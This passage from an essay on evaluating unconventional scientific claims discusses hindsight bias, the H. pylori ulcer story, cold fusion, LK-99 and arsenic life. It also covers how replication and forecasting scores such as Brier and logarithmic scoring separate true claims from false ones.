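Hindsight probably also affects people who read about continental drift today. They know that the continents moved, so the matching coastlines seem vital and the bad measurements of Greenland seem minor. Fano and Macchia, who calculated that drift had an 81 per cent chance of being true on the evidence of about 1930, also knew the answer when they chose their likelihood ratios. Suppose hindsight had inflated each of their four favourable ratios by half, so that the three 9s should have been 6s and the 2.25 should have been 1.5. The odds would fall from 81:19 to 16:19, or a 46 per cent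 chance. A small bias in each judgement can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether geologists were being unreasonable.

### How large the bias is

Later studies have usually found hindsight bias, though it tends to be modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier analyzed 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker for real events than for general-knowledge questions, so the average may overstate its influence on how people read history.

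Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful attempt with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The database also lists a failed attempt from 2024, which may belong to the same project as Seda's study, since both added questions about depression. A 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff is closer to how people judge science. It found that people who had read an experiment's result thought it more likely to recur than people who had read only the design. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40.

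In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that reconstructing how things looked at the time might help. For a scientific dispute, that means reading what the critics wrote before anyone knew who was right.

### Ten names from a list of ridiculed geniuses

Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the present look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Collections of stories about vindicated mavericks also give prominence to the ideas that triumphed. Ten such stories would read the same whether the ten people came from 20 ridiculed proposers or 20,000, so a reader cannot tell from them whether a ridiculed proposer's chance of being right was closer to 50 per cent or 0.05 per cent.

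The stories may also be inaccurate. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists who were supposedly ridiculed and later proved right. He accepted two entries and half-accepted two more, including Chladni's. By the list's own account, nobody had ridiculed the inventors of the transistor or the discoverers of DNA's structure, whose superiors had merely told them to work on something else. Alexander concluded that only about a third of the scientists fitted the pattern, and that most had been doubted only briefly, had kept their colleagues' respect, or had belonged to a sizeable minority. He guessed that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

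The geologist J Harlen Bretz was one of the two who fitted. In the 1920s he argued that an enormous flood had carved the scablands of eastern Washington State, a desert of bare rock and dry channels. Geologists had spent a century replacing biblical catastrophes with slow processes in their explanations, and they saw his proposal as a step backwards. They also reasonably asked where so much water could have come from. It came from a huge lake in Montana, released when the glacier holding it back gave way. According to the list, geologists had fully accepted Bretz's idea by the 1950s, and he later remarked, "All my enemies are dead, so I have no one to gloat over." Even Bretz was only partly right, because geologists now think there were dozens of floods.

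The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius fits the list much less well. He proposed in his doctoral thesis of 1884 that salts dissolved in water split into charged particles. According to the list, chemists considered this crazy and he barely got his degree. That story is accurate only about his examiners in Uppsala, who were unimpressed. Arrhenius sent the thesis to leading chemists elsewhere, and they competed to work with him. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the most eminent, travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. Arrhenius became a professor about ten years after the thesis and won a Nobel Prize about ten years after that.

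Bill Beatty, who compiled the list, published a reply to Alexander, and Alexander answered it. Ten names are too few to support much either way. Even in a random sample, three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. These were the first ten names on the list, and Beatty had chosen the entries to make a point.

Alexander's check was also quick. The short online biographies he used mentioned no opposition to Christian Doppler's theory of how motion changes the colour of light, but the mathematician Joseph Petzval attacked it before the Vienna academy of sciences in 1852. A more thorough search might therefore have raised the score. But even if every scientist on the list had met ridicule, that would not show how often ridiculed scientists succeed, because the list included only successful ones.

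### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

The best-known recent story of this kind is about Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australians who found that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most stomach ulcers. Kao (2000) wrote in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* that the medical community widely ridiculed the discovery, and that Marshall swallowed the bacteria, developed ulcers and cured himself with antibiotics. When the two men won the Nobel Prize, Abbott (2005) wrote in *Medical Nobel awarded for ulcers* that others had dismissed Marshall as a young upstart.

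Warren, a pathologist in Perth, began noticing spiral bacteria on inflamed stomach linings in 1979. In 1982 he and Marshall took samples from 100 consecutive patients having their stomachs examined. The laboratory threw away the first 34 cultures after two days because nothing had grown. The thirty-fifth stayed in the incubator over a long Easter weekend, and colonies appeared. More than half of the patients had the bacterium, including all 13 with an ulcer of the duodenum (the first part of the intestine) and 18 of the 22 with an ulcer of the stomach. Marshall and Warren reported their findings in *The Lancet* in 1983 and 1984, and researchers in several other countries confirmed the association within a year or so.

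The association was striking, but roughly half of the people with the bacterium had no ulcer, and the bacteria might have been harmless organisms that thrive on damaged tissue. The accepted theory, that excess acid causes ulcers, also had good evidence behind it. Kimball Atwood, a doctor, points out in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* that acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. In hindsight the relapses were a clue to another cause, but at the time they looked like further evidence that acid was to blame.

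Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacterium in 1984. He developed pain, nausea and vomiting, signs of gastritis, or inflammation of the stomach lining (Neale, *25 Years in Peptic Ulcers*, 2009). He did not develop an ulcer, contrary to the popular version of the story. In the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, Marshall calls the result "objective evidence that nobody could argue with", and a gastroenterologist describes the experiment as the turning point. The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, but it involved one person and gave no direct evidence about ulcers.

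Only treatment trials could show that the bacterium caused ulcers. If it did, killing it should stop ulcers from coming back, whereas reducing acid would only heal them for a while. Such trials were slow because researchers had to follow patients for about a year to see whether their ulcers returned. They also needed drugs that killed the bacterium, and in one large early study only about a quarter of the treated patients got rid of it. In a trial of 100 patients that Marshall and colleagues reported in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21 per cent of those who had lost the bacterium and 84 per cent of those who still had it. In 1992 David Graham's group in Houston reported that duodenal ulcers came back in 12 per cent of patients who took antibacterial drugs with an acid reducer, and in 95 per cent of those who took only the acid reducer. In February 1994 an expert panel of the US National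 Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

### Resistance, or the time that trials take

Eleven years passed between the first report in *The Lancet* and the panel's recommendation. The time needed for trials explains most of the first five. Researchers had to find a suitable treatment, recruit patients and then wait a year for relapses, so nobody could have finished a good trial much before 1988. The later delay is harder to explain this way, although one positive trial with 100 patients is weak evidence for changing the treatment of millions. By 1992 the difference between relapse rates of 12 and 95 per cent was so large that doctors who still prescribed only acid reducers had little excuse.

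Atwood rejects the idea that dogma delayed the discovery. He argues that it depended on a safe way to take samples from living stomachs, which became widely available only in the late 1970s, and on methods for growing delicate bacteria. He adds that doctors in the same period accepted infectious causes for Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS, so they can't have been closed to such explanations. The comparison is useful but favours his side, because none of those illnesses had a well-supported rival explanation and an effective treatment based on it.

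Marshall met hostility too. He wrote that critics disbelieved his results "because they simply could not be true". Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics Marshall called the "Acid Mafia", told Neale that Marshall had come across as a zealot rather than a scientist. Marshall also recalled critics calling his conclusions premature, which was a reasonable objection in 1984 to the claim that the bacterium caused ulcers. The record suggests that some specialists were rude to Marshall while others confirmed his findings and ran the trials.

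The popular version also treats everyone who had not accepted the theory as a single establishment. Alexander suggests in Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* that ideas pass from specialist researchers to other scientists, then to the people who write guidelines, ordinary practitioners and finally the public. Someone who promotes an idea among practitioners or the public can look like a lone rebel even after many specialists have accepted it. In 1995, a year after the panel's recommendation, about 90 per cent of Americans still blamed ulcers on stress and worry, according to PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #1*.

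A longer delay came before Marshall and Warren's work. In 1940 two American doctors reported spiral bacteria in about 40 per cent of the stomach specimens they examined. In the 1950s another American, Eddy Palmer, looked at more than 1,000 samples and found none, although at least half of the patients must have been infected. He may have used the wrong stain. His false negative result, from a large study that looked careful, probably delayed the discovery more than ridicule did.

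### The Greek doctor who may have got there first

John Lykoudis (d. 1980), a general practitioner in a small Greek town, decided in 1958 that infection caused ulcers and began treating patients with a mixture of antibiotics. He patented the mixture as a pill called Elgaco and claimed to have treated 30,000 people with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, and two years later a disciplinary committee in Athens fined him 4,000 drachmas.

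Lykoudis was right that an infection causes most ulcers, and Atwood thinks there is a good chance that Lykoudis's pill worked. But Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacterium, and his notes don't record how each patient fared. Atwood compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with enzymes and coffee enemas. Both relied on patients' testimonials, said their treatment was harmless, found political allies and begged for a proper trial. In the trial Gonzalez got, patients with pancreatic cancer lived a median of 4.3 months on his regimen and 14 months on chemotherapy, though the comparison is imperfect because they had chosen their own treatment. In Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited*, the surgeon David Gorski quotes a colleague's view that Lykoudis's behaviour was "indistinguishable from the myriad quacks and charlatans" of his time and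 since.

This is a better defense of the officials who didn't believe Lykoudis than of those who refused to test his pill, Elgaco. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial in a state hospital, with 50 patients on Elgaco and 50 on the usual treatment. Gorski says X-rays could have shown whether the ulcers had healed, though he doubts that Lykoudis had enough evidence to justify such a trial.

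Lykoudis's story survives because other people later turned out to be right about bacteria and ulcers. It appears in a book that Marshall edited about researchers who came close to discovering the bacterium. Many doctors blamed bacteria for diseases that bacteria do not cause, but few people would publish a similar book about them. In the early twentieth century, some psychiatrists decided that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity, and they had patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons removed. As a student in the 1970s, Atwood would have bet that sarcoidosis, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis were infections, but when he wrote, decades of searching had found no infectious cause for any of them. Any estimate of how often doctors are right to blame a hidden germ for a disease has to include these cases along with ulcers.

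### "They laughed at Galileo"

People whose ideas are ridiculed often reply that experts laughed at Galileo too. Gruenberger's "Fulton non sequitur" is the same argument, with Fulton and his steamboat as the example. People who argue this way confuse the chance that a correct idea will be ridiculed with the chance that a ridiculed idea is correct. If 5 of 1,000 unconventional proposals are correct, and experts ridicule 80 per cent of the correct ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, they will ridicule 4 correct proposals and about 896 wrong ones. A ridiculed proposal then has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being correct, slightly lower than the 0.5 per cent chance for all the proposals. Ridicule would count in a proposal's favour only if experts were more likely to ridicule correct ideas than wrong ones, and nobody who uses the argument offers evidence of that.

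Galileo is also an odd choice of example. He was a celebrated astronomer, and in 1611 the Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed his main telescopic observations. The Church condemned him in 1633, after he published a book that, as Gorski notes, gave the Pope's words to a character called Simplicio. One of his favourite arguments for the Earth's motion, that it causes the tides, was wrong. Gorski says that someone who claims to be a persecuted Galileo "must also be right."

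Bretz's case alone refutes the rule that an idea must be false if experts ridicule it, so ridicule can't replace an argument. Cases like his can also show how correct ideas get lost, for example through a bad negative study like Palmer's, but not how often this happens.

### What a fair historical study would need

A fair study would list every unconventional proposal made in one field in a given year, say 1900. The researchers would need to search rejected manuscripts, letters to academies and privately printed pamphlets as well as journals, because the usual lists omit forgotten proposals. They would record how experts responded and what evidence existed at the time, and only then find out which proposals proved correct. They would also have to decide in advance how to score a theory like Wegener's, whose central claim was correct but whose mechanism was wrong.

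The people scoring the evidence should not know the outcomes. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking them to ignore what they know would not be enough, so the study would have to disguise famous proposals or leave them out. It would also have to be large. If 5 proposals in 1,000 are correct, researchers would need about 10,000 proposals to find 50 correct ones, roughly the minimum for comparing the early signs of right and wrong ideas.

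Two of the collections described earlier have part of this design. The Göttingen academy's count of Fermat proofs included the forgotten ones, but it covered only one mathematical question. Siler, Lee and Bero tracked both rejected and accepted medical manuscripts, but most of the manuscripts were conventional, and the study measured success by citations rather than by whether the findings were correct.

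## How repeated testing separates claims over time

Anyone studying old proposals has to find out which ones were right. For a laboratory claim, scientists usually do this by *replication*, which means repeating a study, preferably in someone else's laboratory, to see whether the result recurs.

Suppose two teams each report an effect of 2 units, with a measurement error of 1 unit, but one effect is real and the other is a lucky reading. Once better instruments cut the error to 0.1, other laboratories will measure the real effect at about 2, which is now easy to detect, and the false one at about 0. If supporters of the false effect again pick their most favourable run, they might report 0.2, which is a tenth of the original effect and again only just detectable. False effects such as N-rays therefore tend to stay near the limit of detection however good the equipment gets. Real effects often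 shrink a little too, because the first team may have had a lucky reading, but they settle above zero.

Researchers can also use a real effect to make other discoveries, while supporters of a false effect tend to spend their time explaining why other people can't detect it. Lakatos would have called the supporters' research programme degenerating.

### Superconductors and cold fusion

A *superconductor* carries electric current without resistance. In 1986 no known superconductor worked above about 23 kelvin (−250°C), a record that had stood since 1973. Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, had been looking for better ones among metal oxides, which hardly anyone else took seriously. According to Physics Today's *Bednorz and Muller Win Nobel Prize for New Superconducting Materials*, theorists had told Müller that an earlier idea of his could not work, and he "decided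 not to listen to theorists anymore", a remark that would have counted against him on most checklists of crank behaviour.

In January 1986 the pair found that an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper began to superconduct above 30 kelvin. Their paper appeared in September and attracted little attention. A superconductor also expels magnetic fields, which is called the *Meissner effect*. National MagLab's *J. Georg Bednorz* notes that some scientists were sceptical because the pair had not yet tested for this effect. Groups in Tokyo and Houston read the paper and made the material themselves, and on 5 December both presented confirmations at a meeting in Boston. The Tokyo group had also measured the Meissner effect and identified which compound in the mixture was responsible.

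By the end of December several groups had replaced the barium with strontium and reached about 40 kelvin. In February 1987 Paul Chu's group in Houston announced superconductivity above 90 kelvin in a related oxide, and Chinese and Japanese physicists independently reported the same later that month. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that year, although nobody could explain how the new materials worked. Many theorists thought the accepted mechanism could not operate at 90 kelvin.

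Cold fusion began with far more publicity. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had fused nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at room temperature. They had passed a current through a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode in it, and they reported four times as much heat as the electrical power they put in. Nuclei repel one another, so fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees.

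The first attempts to repeat the experiment gave confusing results. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, from December 1989, describes researchers estimating the size of the jar from newspaper photographs, while a group at Caltech guessed wrongly what Pons and Fleischmann had dissolved in the water. Groups in six countries reported neutrons or other particles, usually in sporadic bursts, but many other laboratories found nothing. According to Physics World, many laboratories soon had to retract confirmations they had announced before running adequate controls. When the editor of *Nature* asked Pons and Fleischmann for more details, they said they were too busy and withdrew their paper.

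Many groups that had tried to produce cold fusion presented their results at two large meetings in early May 1989. About two months after the original announcement, failed attempts outnumbered successful ones, according to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989). In November, a panel of 20 experts reported to the US Department of Energy that the evidence for cold fusion was not persuasive.

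The main difficulty was the lack of neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, so each watt of heat should come with roughly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone near the jar. The panel found that experiments reporting neutrons had detected about a trillion times too few to explain the heat. Some newer experiments with better detectors found no fusion products and set upper limits well below the first positive results. Pons and Fleischmann had attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. This meant the low neutron counts didn't rule out their claim, but it also made the claim less probable to begin with.

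| Time since announcement | High-temperature superconductivity | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | September 1986: a paper in a physics journal | 23 March 1989: a press conference |
| About one month | The discoverers complete a Meissner test but don't circulate it | Confirmations, retractions and failures |
| Two to three months | Two independent groups present confirmations | Failures outnumber successes |
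| Five to eight months | Groups in three countries pass 90 kelvin | The Department of Energy's panel is unpersuaded |

An outsider who understood neither subject could have told the two claims apart after two or three months. Counting confirmations after only one month would have favoured the wrong claim. Several laboratories had announced support for cold fusion by late April 1989, but in October 1986 nobody had yet published a confirmation of the superconductor. A nuclear physicist could have been fairly confident much sooner that cold fusion was wrong, by calculating how many neutrons it should have produced.

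Norman Ramsey, the panel's co-chairman, insisted on a more cautious preamble. It explains that scientists can usually confirm or disprove a fairly simple discovery within a few months, but that even the strongest supporters of cold fusion admitted that their experiments worked inconsistently, for unknown reasons. The panel therefore could not say that it had disproved every claim. This is correct, but it gives cold fusion little support. If an experiment is supposed to work only one time in ten, a failure is weak evidence against the effect. A success is also weak evidence for it, unless errors produce false successes much less often than one time in ten.

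The philosopher Huw Price thinks scientists have been too dismissive of cold fusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026). He has a point about the years after 1989, when few scientists would work on the subject, so the lack of later confirmations is weaker evidence against cold fusion than it would be in a busy field. But *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) describes a programme in which researchers at several institutions, who suspected the original verdict had been premature, looked for the effect again. They found no evidence of it, though they learned more about how metals absorb hydrogen.

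### LK-99

In late July 2023 a start-up in Seoul posted two papers online about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. The company's researchers said it was a superconductor at normal pressure and temperatures up to 127°C. Their evidence was a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet and a tenfold drop in electrical resistivity at 104.8°C.

Other laboratories had settled the matter by the middle of August, as the journalist Dan Garisto reported in *Nature* that month. The first attempts to copy LK-99 found no superconductivity, but they were inconclusive, since the copies might have differed from the original. Specialists became confident once other groups had reproduced the misleading signs and explained them:

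- On 7 August a team at Peking University reported that its own samples half-floated because they were weakly magnetic, like iron filings. The magnet lifted one end while the other stayed on the surface.
- On 8 August a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported on copper sulphide, an impurity that the recipe for LK-99 produces. In a sample with 70 per cent copper sulphide, resistivity plunged near 112°C. In one with 5 per cent it changed smoothly.
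- On 14 August a team in Stuttgart reported that it had grown pure crystals of LK-99. They were transparent, purple and insulating, with a resistance of millions of ohms.

Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who had worked on copper sulphide, recognised 104.8°C as soon as he saw it, because copper sulphide changes structure at about 104°C. A laboratory that fails to repeat a result may have made a mistake, but the original claim is much harder to defend once someone can produce the same result from a known impurity. Wood's trick with the prism damaged the case for N-rays in a similar way.

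The Seoul team had not shared its samples, so nobody outside the team could check the original material. This mattered less because the team had reported copper sulphide in its sample.

### The arsenic bacterium

Specialists can judge a claim long before the formal record reflects their judgment. On 2 December 2010 NASA held a news conference about GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California. A team led by Felisa Wolfe-Simon had reported in *Science* that the bacterium could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, which all known life needs, and estimated that arsenic had replaced about 4 per cent of the phosphorus in its DNA. Chemists objected that the bonds holding such DNA together would break quickly in water, and several critics suspected contamination.

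*Science* published eight critical comments in 2011. Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues (2011) maintained in *Response to comments on "A bacterium that can grow using arsenic"* that their interpretation was viable.

The next year, Reaves, Sinha and colleagues (2012), in *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells*, reported tests on bacteria that the original team had supplied. The bacteria did not need arsenic to grow, and the traces of phosphate contaminating the growth medium were enough for some growth. DNA samples from cells grown with arsenic at first contained about as much arsenic as the original team had found. But three rinses in distilled water removed most of it, so it had been residue from the growth medium and not part of the DNA. The researchers found no arsenic in the DNA, using instruments that could have detected about a fiftieth of the level in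 the original paper.

The replication was not exact, because in Reaves's experiments the bacteria would not grow on the published recipe until the team added a small amount of an amino acid or similar nutrient. This makes growth rates harder to compare but has little bearing on the DNA results. A second group, at ETH Zurich, also concluded that the bacterium tolerates arsenic and is very good at scavenging phosphorus, according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*.

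*Science* did not retract the paper until 24 July 2025. Its editor explained that in 2012 the journal initiated retractions only for manipulated data, and its editors saw no fraud or misconduct in this case. The journal's current policy also allows retraction when a paper's experiments do not support its main conclusions. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that the article had 326 citations by the time it was retracted, including those from the eight critical comments.

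Most of the original authors objected to the retraction, writing that they stood by their data and that disputes about a paper's conclusions "are a normal part of the process of science". Ariel Anbar, one of them, told Retraction Watch that the failed replications had not faithfully reproduced the original conditions, and that the team had answered the contamination charge in 2011. He also complained that the editors had mentioned contamination in a blog post but not in the retraction notice. Steven Benner, a chemist who had doubted the result from the start, agreed that the paper should stay. He calls the paper "an object lesson on how wonky results get fixed" in Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*.

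The complaint about the notice seems fair, since a retraction should state the error. But the other objections are mostly about the purpose of retraction, and they add no evidence that the bacterium builds arsenic into its DNA. Cooper (2025), in *Scientists behind controversial 2010 arsenic-based life study clap back*, points out that the team never published follow-up experiments to answer its critics. The dispute continues, and Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) calls the decision a controversial precedent. For thirteen years, though, anyone who relied on *Science* to retract wrong papers would have been misled about this one.

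### Birds that failed the tests

By the early 1960s the evidence for a magnetic sense in birds looked about as poor as the evidence for cold fusion did in 1989. Respected researchers had looked for it and found nothing. Biologists had recently discovered that birds steer by the sun and stars, so they saw little need for another compass. Even after Wiltschko and Merkel's 1966 experiment with robins in Frankfurt, other laboratories had trouble getting the same result.

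In *The discovery of the use of magnetic navigational information*, Wiltschko and Wiltschko (2021) explain that the other experiments went wrong partly because of how researchers analysed the data. A caged robin in the migration season hops in all directions, but slightly more often in the direction it wants to fly. Researchers often tested each night's hops separately, found no significant preference and recorded the bird as not oriented. The Frankfurt group reduced each night to a single average direction and checked whether those directions clustered. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 52 per cent of the time will usually look fair in 100 tosses, but combining 100 such runs would show the bias.

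The cages also differed in size and perch arrangement. Hans Wallraff had published negative results after trying several designs. He then borrowed a Frankfurt cage and found that robins tested in it headed in their migratory direction without seeing the sky. Stephen Emlen, who had also failed to find the effect, ran joint experiments with the Frankfurt group. The birds shifted their headings when the experimenters turned magnetic north by 120 degrees.

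Other researchers tried to train birds to respond to a magnetic field as they might to a light. They put a bird in a box, changed the field and gave a reward or a shock. Two such studies with pigeons succeeded and eleven failed. The Wiltschkos argue that the task made no sense to the birds, because the Earth's field never changes suddenly and a bird that isn't going anywhere has no reason to consult it. Garcia's rats had likewise failed to connect a flavour with a shock. Later experimenters set up the field before the bird entered and required the bird to move in a particular magnetic direction. Chickens, zebra finches and pigeons all learned to do this.

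A failed replication counts more against a claim when the test has high *power*, the probability of detecting the effect if it exists. Suppose a test gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. If its power is 90 per cent, the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.10/0.95, so one failure divides the odds that the effect is real by about 9.5. If its power is only 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, and one failure hardly changes the odds.

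The same calculation works for the pigeon studies. If each had a power of 50 per cent, the combined likelihood ratio for two successes and eleven failures would be:

(0.50/0.05)² × (0.50/0.95)¹¹ ≈ 0.09

The studies would then count heavily against a magnetic sense. With a power of 10 per cent, the ratio would be:

(0.10/0.05)² × (0.90/0.95)¹¹ ≈ 2.2

The same thirteen studies would slightly favour a magnetic sense, even though eleven of them failed. The calculation also treats the studies as independent. If all eleven failures came from the same mistake in the training method, together they should count as little more than one failure.

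Supporters of a claim can also use low power as an excuse for failed replications, much as supporters of cold fusion could say that other laboratories were doing the experiment wrong. The Wiltschkos have a stake in the question, since one of them ran the original robin experiments. But they can name the faults in the failed replications, and Wallraff and Emlen got positive results with the Frankfurt cages after publishing negative ones of their own. Nobody found a procedure that let critics of cold fusion produce the heat reliably. In the arsenic case, Reaves and colleagues measured the smallest amount of arsenic their instruments could detect, so their negative result is strong evidence even though they changed the recipe.

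### When testing works quickly

Repeated testing quickly separates true claims from false ones when the claims make clear predictions and independent people can test them cheaply and get results soon. The LK-99 claim met all of these conditions well enough that laboratories on three continents examined it within weeks.

A claim that misses even one of them can take much longer or cost much more to test. The cold fusion equipment was simple enough for a first-year chemistry laboratory, but Pons and Fleischmann gave too few details, and nobody could say when the heat was supposed to appear. The Department of Energy's panel used an estimate that laboratories worldwide had spent $40 million looking for it. Marshall and Warren's theory made a clear prediction about ulcers, but doctors had to wait a year to see whether the ulcers came back. Independent testing is harder when only one group has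 the samples or the instrument, because others may be able to check the analysis but not the measurement.

Some claims meet none of these conditions, such as grand theories of where civilisation will be in several centuries. Nobody can rerun history, the forecasts are usually vague, there is only one civilisation to observe, and everyone who proposed the theory will be dead before anyone can check it. Theories about other universes that cannot affect ours also fail every condition, as do many accounts of single events in the remote past that left no known traces. A claim about an asteroid impact is different, because geologists in several countries can look for debris in sediments of the right age.

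## Whether forecasters can tell in advance

People often have to judge a claim before anyone has finished testing it. They can estimate the probability that it will pass, and researchers can measure how accurate those estimates were once the test is finished.

### From a claim to a question

A forecaster starts by turning the claim into a question with a date and a test. In July 2023, soon after the Seoul team announced LK-99, a user posted *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The user wanted a replication to show zero electrical resistance, the Meissner effect and a sharp change in heat capacity. Traders soon raised cases that these tests didn't settle, such as a sample with thin superconducting threads inside an insulator, and the user published longer rules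 in August.

Whether a finding counts as replicated can depend on the method used to judge it. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, judged their replications by thirteen methods and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. A forecaster who doesn't know which method will be used can't give a useful probability.

The forecaster then takes a base rate and adjusts it for the details of the case. Nobody had confirmed a superconductor that worked at room temperature and normal pressure, so a forecaster might have started by giving LK-99 a 2 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose the video and the drop in resistivity were three times as likely if LK-99 was a superconductor as if the claim was a mistake. The odds would rise to 3 to 49, or about 6 per cent. Forecasters repeat the adjustment as evidence arrives, and score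 their answers when the question closes.

### Scoring the answers

The most common score is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose one of 20 unconventional claims is true. A sceptic who gives them all 0 per cent is off by 1 on the true claim and by nothing on the rest, for a score of 1/20 = 0.050. A forecaster who knows the base rate but can't tell the claims apart gives each one 5 per cent and scores:

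(0.95² + 19 × 0.05²) / 20 = 0.0475

A forecaster who gives the true claim 50 per cent and the others 5 per cent scores:

(0.50² + 19 × 0.05²) / 20 ≈ 0.015

The Brier score therefore rewards forecasters who can tell true claims from false ones, but a sceptic who dismisses every claim scores only slightly worse on average than someone who gives every claim a 5 per cent chance. The sceptic may even score better on a particular batch. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true, about 36 per cent of batches of 20 will contain no true claims, and the sceptic will score perfectly on those.

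The *logarithmic score* penalises the sceptic much more heavily. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As p approaches zero, −ln(p) grows without limit.

| Answers to the 20 claims | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to all | 0.050 | Infinite |
| 1% to all | 0.049 | 0.24 |
| 5% to all | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 50% to the true claim, 5% to the rest | 0.015 | 0.08 |
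| 50% to all | 0.25 | 0.69 |

One rationale for the infinite penalty is that, under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, so a sceptic who means 0 per cent literally could never learn that the claim was true. But the penalty also means that one careless answer can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

Two skills affect these scores. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often claims succeed, and *resolution* is how well the forecaster separates claims that succeed from claims that fail. In this example, a forecaster who answers 5 per cent for every claim is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and so can't pick out the one true claim.

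### Betting on replications

Most of the evidence on whether scientists have this skill comes from bets on replications. In an early study by Anna Dreber and colleagues, published in 2015, researchers traded contracts on whether psychology findings would replicate. Each contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.70 is roughly a forecast of 70 per cent. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published a similar study of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these with two other projects. In all four, the traders had also given their own probabilities in a survey.

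| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber, 2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer, 2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 51 per cent of the findings, so the traders clearly had some ability to tell which ones would replicate. They were too optimistic, though, because their average final price of 0.63 implied a 63 per cent chance of replication, and only about 49 per cent of the findings replicated. They were also more reliable when they expected failure, since only 3 of the 31 findings they bet against replicated, while about a third of the other 72 failed.

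This level of skill would be much less useful for unconventional proposals. The markets predicted replication for 47 of the 50 findings that replicated and 25 of the 53 that didn't, so a favourable prediction roughly doubled the odds that a finding would replicate. If only 5 in 1,000 unconventional claims are true, a favourable prediction made with the same skill would raise a claim's chance of being true from 0.5 to about 1 per cent.

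The largest recent test was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49 per cent of the 164 papers that researchers tried to replicate held up. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets classified 73 per cent of findings correctly and structured group discussions 68 per cent. Only 37 replications were available to check these forecasts, so the markets' true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 85 per cent.

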